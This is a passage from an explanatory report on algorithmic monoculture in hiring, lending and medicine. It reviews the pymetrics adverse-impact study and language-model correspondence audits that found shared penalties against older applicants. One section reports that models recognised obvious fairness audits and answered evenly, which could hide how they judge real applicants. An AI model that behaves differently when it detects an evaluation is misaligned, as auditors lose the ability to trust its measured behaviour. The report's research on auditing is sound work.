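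Studies of forecasting seem to show that changing vendors gains almost nothing, but they are harder to interpret. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of one model made errors with an average correlation of 0.68. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth is

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × correlation)

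so ten copies are worth about 1.4 forecasters. A simulated market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of one model working alone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although these come from three different companies.

The two sets of figures are not comparable because the first study recorded only whether each forecast was right or wrong, while the second subtracted the actual outcome, 1 or 0, from each model's stated probability. Any two sensible forecasters will have correlated errors on the second measure, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. If every event is a coin toss and two people independently give probabilities close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96. Some of the models'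 forecasts were also so close to 0 or 1 that the outcomes may have been in their training data.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide to independence than the vendor's name. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together. Texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together than unrelated texts do. After they removed the effects of length and of the mix of characters, the measure predicted shared wrong answers on all ten separate benchmarks they checked, even between models of similar accuracy whose answers had similar meanings. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22.

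Tieman and Markou also used the measure to choose groups of five models. When each group answered by majority vote, the most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. They think the gain was small partly because existing models differ little, even though they come from many providers.

Using another vendor's model therefore makes failures somewhat more independent, which can be enough to make a difference to an applicant. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* found that people were rarely excluded without any recourse, even though its 50 models were similar. Similarly, in the simulated labour market, most of the people whom a single model would have shut out got an interview from a firm that used a different one.

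How often two models make the same errors depends heavily on which two are compared, and public information may be a poor guide. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The figure for two Llama models known to be related was lower, at 97%, yet they knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models. An employer that replaced one of these two models with the other would have changed supplier but kept nearly all the same errors, at least on those questions.

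## Evidence from one hiring vendor used by 156 employers

Leaderboards and simulated markets show that different models make many of the same mistakes, but they don't measure how often real applicants are rejected repeatedly. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, looks for repeated rejections in records from pymetrics, which assesses applicants through online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily and could require the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto the findings.

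### Models built from current employees

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. Pymetrics turned their play into numerical features. To build a model for a role, it used at least 50 people already doing that job as positive examples and random people from its database as negative examples. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applicants.

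Here the model learns directly from an institution's past choices. The label "current employee" means only that the firm once hired someone who has not left. The people used as negative examples had not failed at the job, and some might have done it well. The model therefore learns what distinguishes the firm's staff from other people, including anything its past recruiters favoured that is irrelevant to the work. For example, if a bank has always hired confident risk-takers and they play one of the games boldly, bold play will raise later applicants' scores even if cautious people do the job just as well.

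Employers chose which employees served as training examples. The Financial Times' *AI tools lead to ‘clear racial disparities’ in job hiring* describes them as top employees, which would make the label more informative. But placementist's *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study*, a recruiter's critique, objects that the study doesn't show they performed well. Either way, the examples are all people the firm hired, so they cannot include anyone it wrongly turned away.

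The features included no names, photographs or work histories. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, guesses that how people play the games acts as a proxy for race. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, she gave the example of a balloon-popping game and said that risk may look different to someone living in poverty. She also thinks the workforces used for training were probably not very diverse, but the data do not show their make-up.

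Pymetrics tried to prevent racial gaps by constraining its models during training. Outside researchers it funded had inspected seven models and confirmed that it applied these constraints. But a model can satisfy such a constraint on the data used to build it and still produce a gap among later applicants.

### Adverse impact, pooled and by position

US regulators check for discrimination by comparing selection rates:

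impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ most selected group's selection rate

When Bommasani, Bana and colleagues pooled all the positions, they found that pymetrics had recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. A selection procedure has adverse impact on a group if this ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant, so the pooled gap was too small to prompt scrutiny. Pymetrics' own researchers had reached the same result in an earlier study, which reported only aggregate results.

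An invented example with two positions shows what pooling can hide.

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Both, pooled | 200 of 300 (67%) | 200 of 300 (67%) | 1.00 |

The finance model has adverse impact on Black applicants, and no model favours them. The gap disappears from the pooled figures because more Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the model recommended most people. Pooling can also hide a gap when models favour a group for one job and disfavour it for another. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses this second case to explain the study.

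US guidelines apply the test to each job, so the researchers repeated it position by position. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
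| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Some gaps will appear by chance when hundreds of positions are tested, so the researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. This reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. After the correction, about 17% of computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3% of sales positions. Gaps between men and women were much rarer, with adverse impact on women at 17 positions and on men at one.

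Some reports have overstated these results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, applies the 10.6% to all the jobs in the dataset, but it is a share of the 772 positions tested. The article's headline also states that bias affects over 25% of Black applicants. The 25.9% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, and pymetrics recommended many of those applications. A better measure of the loss is how many more applications would have gone forward if pymetrics had recommended each group at those positions as often as the most selected group. That is 11,513 applications from Black applicants (7.5% of all they sent) and 29,320 from Asian applicants (3.8%).

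Stanford HAI's summary, written by the study's researchers, also goes too far in concluding that the tools increase racial bias. The study has no data on whom these employers would have selected without pymetrics, so the tools could have widened or narrowed the racial gaps.

Only 40% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result, partly because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. For example, if a model recommends 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the gap is statistically significant with 300 White and 100 Black applicants, but not with 30 and 10. The measured gaps could also be too large or too small if applicants who reported their race differed from those who did not. The data are global, and London is the most common city among applicants, so some of the positions may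 fall outside US law.

A gap at one position does not prove that the model misjudged anyone, since the groups who applied may have differed in ways that matter for the job. The study also does not show that training on current employees caused the gaps. Researchers could test this by retraining the models with a different label, such as later job performance. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with the health algorithm when they replaced cost with illness as the label.

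### Refusals at several positions

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a refusal. In their data, 84% of people applied to only one position, so they could not be refused repeatedly. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% were not recommended for any. The 4% figure is the study's most quoted figure for systemic rejection, but it is based on only about 21 people. The 10% figure is much more reliable because it is based on about 3,600.

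Total refusal was more common than the independence baseline predicted at every number of applications. If each position independently refused between 42% and 50% of applicants, roughly 3% to 6% of people who applied to four positions would be refused by all of them, as would no more than about 0.1% of those who applied to ten. Between four and ten applications, each extra one cut the observed rate of total refusal by only about 15%, whereas independent decisions would have cut it by half or more. More people than expected were also recommended for every position they applied to.

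Shared models explain little of this. The 42 shared models linked 142 pairs of employers, but very few people applied to two employers through the same model. A more important reason is probably that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, so someone who played them badly because of a headache would have the same poor results in every application that year. Different models could then all give that person a low score without sharing any bias against a group. The researchers could have checked for this by comparing people's results before and after they replayed the games, but they did not report doing so.

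The study also counts positions, not employers. Pymetrics had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so someone who applied for several jobs at one company may have been assessed by the same model each time. The researchers do not report systemic rejection separately for people who applied to different companies. Lichtenberg's statement that rejection by one company meaningfully predicts rejection by the next is plausible, but these figures do not measure how strong that relationship is.

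Differences between applicants could also account for these rates. Suppose 11% of people have a 90% chance of refusal at every position, everyone else has a 40% chance, and each person's outcomes are independent across positions. Then 9.5% of people get four refusals out of four and 3.8% get ten out of ten, very close to the observed rates. The 11% might be poor candidates for all these jobs, or the games might measure their ability badly. The study has no measure of how well anyone would have done the work, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their conclusions about systemic rejection, but not the finding of adverse impact, which requires no such measure.

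People who find work tend to stop applying, so those who sent ten applications may include unusually many people whom pymetrics kept refusing. The baseline accounts for this only if it uses refusal rates from the same group.

### The comparison with invented applicants

The researchers compared these results with the correspondence audit of 108 large US companies in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). In that audit, employers contacted 24% of the invented applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The table gives results for some of the "applicants" that Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reconstructed from the résumés.

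| Applications | Number of "applicants" | Expected to get no contact | Got no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The small differences go in both directions, and a chi-squared test found no significant departure from independence (p = 0.69). The researchers therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised algorithmic assessment.

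The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Kline and colleagues made the résumés equally appealing, but they also drew new work histories and schools for each application. A grouped "applicant" could therefore have a strong history in the application to one firm and a weaker one in the next, whereas a real person has the same strengths and weaknesses in every application. And where an employer required a personality test or other assessment, the economists filled in answers that would pass, which removed the kind of screening that pymetrics sells.

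The jobs and decisions also differed. The audit covered entry-level work in the United States and measured whether an employer made contact, which could reflect a recruiter's judgement as well as software. Pymetrics assessed people around the world for jobs up to director level. The comparison therefore cannot show that sharing a vendor caused the excess, and Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence.

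### Running every model on the same people

Because pymetrics could rerun its models, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues could also study what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run 495 of its models on them. The company's software had changed over the years, so only 939 of the applicants had usable results.

No one in the sample was refused by all 495 models. The least favoured person got 52 recommendations, about 11% of the total. Placementist cites this result against the claim that AI rejects people everywhere. But a recommendation is little use to someone who is unlikely to be able to take the job, such as a warehouse worker in Ohio recommended for a finance job in London.

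The researchers therefore also tried a narrower set of jobs. For each person, they took the models that had actually assessed that person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with those. For example, if you had applied to a bank, and someone else had applied to both that bank and an insurer, the insurer's model would be added to your set. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each set and counted how often all the drawn models rejected the person.

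This rate first fell below 0.1% at 25 models, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The least favoured people account for much of the difference. If the person with 52 recommendations applied to ten models drawn at random from the 495, all ten would reject them about a third of the time. With 25 models, this would still happen about 6% of the time. Real applicants might need to send more than 25 applications to be assessed by 25 models, because several positions can use the same model.

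The simulation is better evidence of correlation than the records of actual applications, because every draw consists of different models and a person's earlier rejections do not affect how many models assess them. But it still uses one set of game results per person, and it cannot show whether the people with few recommendations were unsuitable for the jobs.

### From a low score to a lost job

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues do not know what hiring managers did with applicants who were not recommended. They think rejection was very likely, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all. However, they cite research in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking between 18% and 31% of the time.

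If each employer independently considered 20% of the people whom pymetrics did not recommend, the share of people whom no employer considered would fall from 10% to about 4% among those with four applications, and from 4% to about 0.4% among those with ten. The study also covers only pymetrics' clients, so someone with ten refusals there may have found work at a firm that never used pymetrics.

Pymetrics trained a small classifier for each role on game results, rather than using a foundation model. Its clients mainly shared the games, the stored results and the method of building models. Employers that use the same language model to read CVs share its pretraining instead, and an applicant can rewrite a CV between applications. The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other kinds of screening. Placementist makes the same point more forcefully, noting that the paper opens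 with Hirevue's reach among large companies but studies a different vendor. It still accepts that pooled audits can hide discrimination at individual positions, and advises employers not to rely on them.

The vendor has not publicly answered the findings. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to requests for comment from the Financial Times or from Lichtenberg, who wrote for Fortune. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could start correcting problems as soon as it learned of negative findings and have the paper describe those efforts, but the paper describes none.

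## Whether different language models disadvantage the same groups

At pymetrics, racial gaps varied from one position to the next, so a group that did badly at one employer might do well at another. But if language models all marked down the same groups, members of those groups would face the same disadvantage at every firm, even if the firms bought from rival developers. Researchers look for such shared biases with correspondence audits, the method economists use to test employers.

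### How an audit of a language model works

The auditor gives the model two applications that differ only in a signal of race, sex or age, with the same instructions for each. An employer who received both for one vacancy might notice that they are nearly identical, but a model can judge each one in a separate request that doesn't include the other.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models in this way. They wrote four pairs of applications for each of about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. Each pair had a distinctively Black name on one application and a distinctively White name on the other. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to phone the candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

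A pair that gets the same answer twice adds nothing to the gap, which depends only on the split pairs:

gap = (pairs with a yes for the White name only − pairs with a yes for the Black name only) ÷ all pairs

For GPT-3.5, the gap was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. This is about the same as the gap in the audit of 108 large US employers. If the model favoured neither group, chance would almost never divide its 1,396 split pairs this unevenly.

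GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023, and the only one that favoured White or male names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no clear preference. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal, but one old model is weak evidence of a trend, and they did not compare any model before and after post-training. GPT-3.5's preference also depends on the test, since the model favoured African Americans in Huijzer and Chen's test.

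### Ten models before and after post-training

Bone and colleagues tested open models from ten developers, including Google, Nvidia, Alibaba and Mistral. They tested both the base version of each model, which had only been pretrained, and the post-trained version. Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to choose which one to interview. The researchers chose 76 occupations in which most jobs require a bachelor's degree but not a higher one, and generated the vacancies and applicants by sampling job titles, skills and degrees from real online data for those occupations.

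They created ten of these contests for each occupation. In each contest, one applicant stayed the same while the other took on eight identities in turn. Each identity had a name suggesting a Black or White man or woman, and a graduation year implying an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Every model judged each identity 20 times, with each applicant listed first in half of the trials, for a total of 121,600 choices per model. The callback rate is the share of the 20 choices that went to the applicant whose identity varied.

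The table counts the models with a statistically significant preference.

| Applicant's trait | Base versions | Post-trained versions | Effect on callback rate, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black name | 5 favour, 3 penalise | 5 favour, 0 penalise | About 0 to +5 points |
| Female name | 7 favour, 0 penalise | 8 favour, 0 penalise | About 0 to +10 points |
| Older | 0 favour, 5 penalise | 0 favour, 10 penalise | −1 to −13 points |

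All ten post-trained models penalised older applicants, although the size of the penalty varied widely. Their average penalty grew from about 2 points before post-training to about 6 after it. The developer of one model, Olmo, had published versions from intermediate stages. Olmo's age penalty doubled from 5 to 10 points when the developer trained it on example answers, and barely changed in later stages.

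The preference for Black applicants was smaller and less consistent. Post-training moved the models towards Black applicants by 1.5 points on average, but most of that shift came from Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4. Their base versions had penalised Black names by about 7 points, and post-training removed nearly all of the penalty.

### Shared bias and shared judgement

Two models may turn down the same person because both penalise a trait, or because both rate the other applicant's skills higher. Bone and colleagues used the eight identities to separate these two causes. To measure shared bias, they took the callback rate for each identity, subtracted the rate for the young White man in the same contest, and checked whether the differences were correlated between models. To measure agreement on everything else, they averaged the rates for all eight identities in each contest, which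 cancels out the effect of identity, and correlated the averages between models.

Suppose one model chooses an applicant over a rival 60% of the time when he is described as a young White man and 50% when he is described as an older one, and a second model does so 90% and 80% of the time. Both models choose him ten percentage points less often when he is older, which is a shared bias. Both also tend to prefer him to the rival, but that agreement is unrelated to age.

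Post-training raised the average correlation between two models by 0.092 for bias and by 0.377 for everything else. This comparison probably understates how much bias the models share, because random error pulls correlations towards zero and affects the bias figures more. A callback rate based on 20 choices can have a random error of about 11 points, which is larger than most of the biases in the table, while an average over all eight identities uses 160 choices and has an error of about 4 points. But another result also suggests that bias was the smaller part of the increase. The match between applicant and vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in base models' callback rates and 16.5% in post-trained models', while race, sex and age together explained about 1.5% in both.

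The researchers counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time, a test they adapted from Kim and colleagues' simulated labour market. Exclusion rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones. The figure would be about 1% if each model independently had an even chance of preferring either applicant, and about 50% if all ten were identical, because one applicant loses each comparison. Ten flawless judges would also exclude about half, so some of the rise may have come from the models becoming more consistent. A model that always picked the first name on the list would give everyone a callback rate of exactly 50%, so it would never count towards anyone's exclusion.

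The exclusion rates for the eight identities ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% with the post-trained ones. Because all eight had the same qualifications, the differences between them come from identity alone. But even the least excluded group after post-training had a higher rate than the most excluded group before it, so bias against particular groups cannot explain most of the rise. Age accounted for most of the remaining inequality. The average rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

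Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made the inequality between groups worse. The gap between the highest and lowest exclusion rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 points, but the ratio between them fell from 2.9 to 1.8 because exclusion rose for everyone.

The rest of the agreement may not reflect merit either. The study measured an applicant's match by how similar their job title, degree and skills were to the text of the vacancy, and has no evidence of who would have done the job well. The prompts also named each applicant's university, which the researchers did not control for. If post-training had taught all ten models to prefer famous universities, their agreement would look like shared judgement of qualifications.

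The exclusion rate depends heavily on the form of the question, so the 17.3% figure is not a forecast for a real labour market. When the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion was below 1% for every group with the base models and between 47% and 55% with the post-trained ones. Under both forms of the question, exclusion was higher after post-training, and older applicants fared worse.

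### Why the direction matters

Three of the base models penalised Black names, as would be expected if models simply disadvantaged the groups that employers have tended to reject. None of the post-trained versions penalised Black names, several favour Black applicants, and most favour women.

The penalty that all ten post-trained models share is against older people, and only half of the base models had it. Prejudice against older workers is long-standing, and the people who write or select example answers for post-training may share it. If so, the models would have learned it from developers' recent training material, and records of past hiring need not have played any part. A group can therefore be disadvantaged at many employers at once even if the models did not learn the bias from those employers' past decisions.

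Models may penalise older applicants partly because their careers look slower, and not only because of age prejudice. The profiles gave a single job title without saying how long the person had held it, so an applicant who graduated in 1996 could have the same title as one who graduated in 2018. The older applicant loses the interview whatever the cause, but a fuller CV might reduce a penalty for seemingly slow progress.

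### Pain treatment

Minority patients in the United States receive less treatment for pain than White patients, and a model trained on medical text could learn to recommend less for them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in November 2026, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some models were run with more than one setting, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations. All 24 answered six short cases, and 17 of them also answered 50 cases written by a clinician. The patient was Black, White, Hispanic or Asian and a man or a woman. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others only implied them through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment.

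The researchers made 1,386 comparisons with a White man who had the same symptoms. None remained statistically significant after they corrected for all the comparisons in the study. Six passed a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients, with pain ratings about 0.15 to 0.17 points higher or opioids offered about ten percentage points more often. On the clinician's cases, the data ruled out any difference in pain ratings much larger than a quarter of a point. The data on opioids were less precise, and for nine of 238 comparisons they could not rule out a gap of more than ten percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid.

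Differences between the models were much larger. For the same 50 cases, one model recommended the high dose for the White man in 6% of its responses and another in 93%. Gemma 3 recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when the researchers ran it through a different provider at a different numerical precision. Two hospitals might therefore make different prescribing errors even if both used Gemma 3. An audit that only compares groups would also miss a model that recommended too high a dose for every patient.

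In medicine, other traits may matter more than race and sex. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage by Jarrett and colleagues, in which a patient's psychiatric history, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. If several models share a bias against homeless patients, an audit of only race and sex would miss it.

### Mortgages

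*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), an audit of language models in lending, found a substantial penalty. The researchers started from real mortgage applications that US lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods that were at least half Black or half Hispanic, or at least 30% Asian. They copied each application and replaced the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. Four small open models judged 8,373 of these pairs.

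Llama-3.1-8B refused the minority-neighbourhood version 12.0 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 8.8 points for a version of the same model adapted for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B. The widest gap was 20.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. Three of the four models had a clear gap in the same direction, but two of those three share the same pretraining, so they are not three independent cases.

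Mistral refused applications from minority and White neighbourhoods at equal rates, but when it refused both versions of an application, it gave more reasons for refusing the one from the minority neighbourhood. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it cited the catch-all reason "other" in 51.3% of these refusals, against 7.7% for the matched White neighbourhoods. That reason gives applicants little to act on, whereas they can pay off debts or correct an error about income.

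The result for names is different. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found that models approved mortgages equally often for applicants with Black-associated and White-associated names. One of these models was Llama-3.1-8B, which also had the strongest preference for Black names in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. So the same model favoured Black names for jobs, treated Black and White names equally for mortgages, and refused more applications from minority neighbourhoods.

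Post-training may have made the model careful about names but not about neighbourhoods. However, the two mortgage audits also differed in other ways. Tripathy and Buckmann gave their models credit scores. Agarwal and colleagues had none, so their models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues also used one prompt format for all four models instead of the format each was trained on. Their prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority share, which a lender has no need to give a model. A postcode might have a similar effect, but they did not test one.

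Other loan data show less agreement between models. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) used records from Germany, Ghana and the United States and found that different models penalised different groups. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, had no disparity on either of two fairness measures in the German data, while Gemma-2-27b-it had the largest disparity on one of them in the US data.

Models agree more when the question invites a stereotype. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested 12 models, most of them designed to return a choice with a probability instead of writing text. They used the BBQ benchmark, where a model might have to choose which of two people fits a description, sometimes without enough information to tell. Of 143 scores covering 11 kinds of group, 97 were statistically significant, and 94 of those leaned towards the stereotype. However,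 nine of the 13 configurations were Alibaba's Qwen models or were built on them, so much of this agreement may come from a common origin.

### When the audit affects the answer

The design of an audit can also affect its result. In the BBQ test, swapping two answer options changed up to 72.6% of one model's choices and none of another's. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) investigated whether such effects could explain why audits disagree. They started from Martin Lukk's study of charitable aid, in which models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

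Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, consumer credit and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 12 applications in each field and put 40 different names on them. In each request, they asked the model to rate one application from 1 to 5, give a yes-or-no decision on one, or rank four. They chose the main test before collecting any data.

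They did not find the reversal. None of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names in each field and format, was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or sex on rank was 0.049. Both effects are small, and although the effect of order may be larger, the margin of error is too wide to be sure.

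The evidence against a demographic effect is strongest for hiring, where the data rule out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a list of four. The study could have missed penalties of up to 0.13 places in credit and 0.23 in triage. To test their method, the researchers added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, which were about the size of the effects in dispute.

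Models can also identify an obvious audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented one application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties can't show whether the models treat racial groups fairly. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

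The researchers therefore disguised the comparison by mixing applications of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models then described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time. When the question was multiple choice and included a fairness test as an option, they picked it 70% of the time. They picked it just as often for sets of applications with no racial contrast, so offering the option seems to have prompted the answer.

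This problem mainly affects audits that show a model several copies of the same application. When the models had judged a single application and were asked the open question, none described the request as a fairness test. Tripathy and Buckmann, like Gao and colleagues, showed models one applicant at a time, and Bone and colleagues showed two applicants with different qualifications, so the objection applies less to all three studies.

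### What an audit must control

Candidates from each group need to appear in each position equally often, and their applications must be equally strong. Vohra and Ravikiran's test had given Black names to weaker applications. Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower under one wording of the instructions, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications.

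Tests also need several names for each group. Young and Matthews used two names for White men in their six short cases, and one model gave slightly lower pain ratings to "Greg Baker" than to anyone else. If that had been the only name for White men, the model would have appeared to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's.

Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. One model in the pain study changed its rating in 35% of repeats. Auditors therefore need to measure this background rate before they treat a changed answer as bias. Young and Matthews cite their own earlier study of triage, in which swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. They also cite work by other researchers in which repeating an identical prompt changed 2.5% to 23.7% of clinical decisions. Some of the gender effect could therefore be random.

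Test cases must also require the model to make a judgement. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. An audit based on those cases would have found no bias in those two models because they made no assessment of their own.

### Which findings hold up

There is fairly strong evidence that recent models do not share a penalty against Black or female names. It comes from audits of many developers' models, in hiring and medicine, using different question formats. Where a preference appears, it usually favours Black or female applicants. Even in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, ratings leaned slightly towards Black names, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction. But a name is only one signal of race, and these results do not show that the prejudice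 against African American English found in earlier studies of models has disappeared.

The penalty for older applicants is the best-supported case of different models disadvantaging the same group. Bone and colleagues balanced the order of the applicants, used hundreds of names and found the penalty both when models chose between two people and when they rated one. Vohra and Ravikiran did not vary age, so their results are not evidence against it. Huijzer and Chen found a preference for younger people in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which extends the pattern to an eleventh developer, OpenAI. All of this evidence comes from those two older models and from open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so it does not show whether the largest current commercial models penalise age.

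The neighbourhood penalty in mortgage lending is less certain. Researchers could check it by repeating the audit, this time including credit scores, using each model's own prompt format, and giving a postcode instead of the neighbourhood's minority share. If the gap remained across unrelated models, applicants from the penalised neighbourhoods could face the same disadvantage even at lenders that use different suppliers.

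## Whether shared failures do more harm than separate ones

If every model on the market penalises older applicants, as all ten post-trained models in one audit did, the same people may be rejected by otherwise unrelated employers. Critics of monoculture think this does more harm than the same number of rejections spread over more people. They rely on a moral claim, that exclusion from every opportunity is especially bad, and a factual claim, that sharing a model excludes more people in this way. A separate worry is that employers may hire weaker candidates if they all use the same model.

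### The argument from exclusion

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, set out most of the moral case. In the same year Bommasani and colleagues, with Kathleen Creel again among the authors, added an argument about equality. Put together, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. A single refusal by an employer or lender does not usually wrong the applicant, even if the reason for it is arbitrary.
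2. Refusals from every employer, or every lender, do a person serious harm.
3. A practice that causes such serious harm needs a justification.
4. When many deployers use the same model, or models trained on the same data, more people get refusals everywhere.
5. If the model's criteria are arbitrary, nothing justifies this harm. If they serve the deployers well, that may still not be justification enough.
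6. So sharing a model can be wrong even where each refusal, taken alone, would not be.

The first premise may seem surprising. Creel and Hellman call a selection method arbitrary if the evidence suggests that another available method would better serve the aims of the organisation using it. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a lender's records all happened to default, and its model learned to refuse everyone from Williams. The lender loses good customers, but it has no duty to applicants to run its business well. A Williams graduate would have a complaint if the lender had promised to use other criteria or had refused them because of their race, but then the wrong would be the broken promise or the discrimination rather than the arbitrariness.

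Bommasani and colleagues support the second premise with the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that people in a just society must be able to relate as equals. Someone who can't get any job has no choice of occupation and no recognition for productive work, and others may come to see them as inferior. The harm therefore has a threshold. If ten people each apply to ten employers, one refusal each does little damage, but ten refusals for one of them could leave that person without work. Bommasani and colleagues add that refusals from most employers may sometimes be enough.

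The argument applies even if the victims do not share a race or sex, so a model that passed every test of group fairness could still cause the harm. It also applies when the organisations use different vendors. Creel and Hellman point out that good data are expensive, so rival companies may train on the same few datasets.

The fourth premise is the most vulnerable, as Bommasani and colleagues partly recognised. If there are more candidates than jobs, some candidates won't get a job, however employers choose.

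### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan base their reply on this point. If 100 people want 90 jobs and employers fill every job, sharing a model changes which ten people are out of work, but not how many. The same was true in the simulated labour market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. Peng and Garg (2023) had reached the same conclusion in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, using a mathematical model of a large job market.

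Separate models do not necessarily protect people better than a shared one, as a case from Hedden and Raghavan shows. Candidates A, B and C apply to two firms with one job each, and Firm 1 hires first. We know nothing about the models, so we treat every ranking as equally likely. If the firms share a model, the candidate it ranks last misses out. With separate models, a candidate can miss out even if the two models don't both rank them last.

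If the firms share a model, there are six possible rankings. C gets no job in the two that put C last (A, B, C and B, A, C), so the chance is 2 in 6.

If each firm has its own model, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C gets no job in these cases:

- Firm 1 ranks A first (two rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (three rankings), which makes six pairs.
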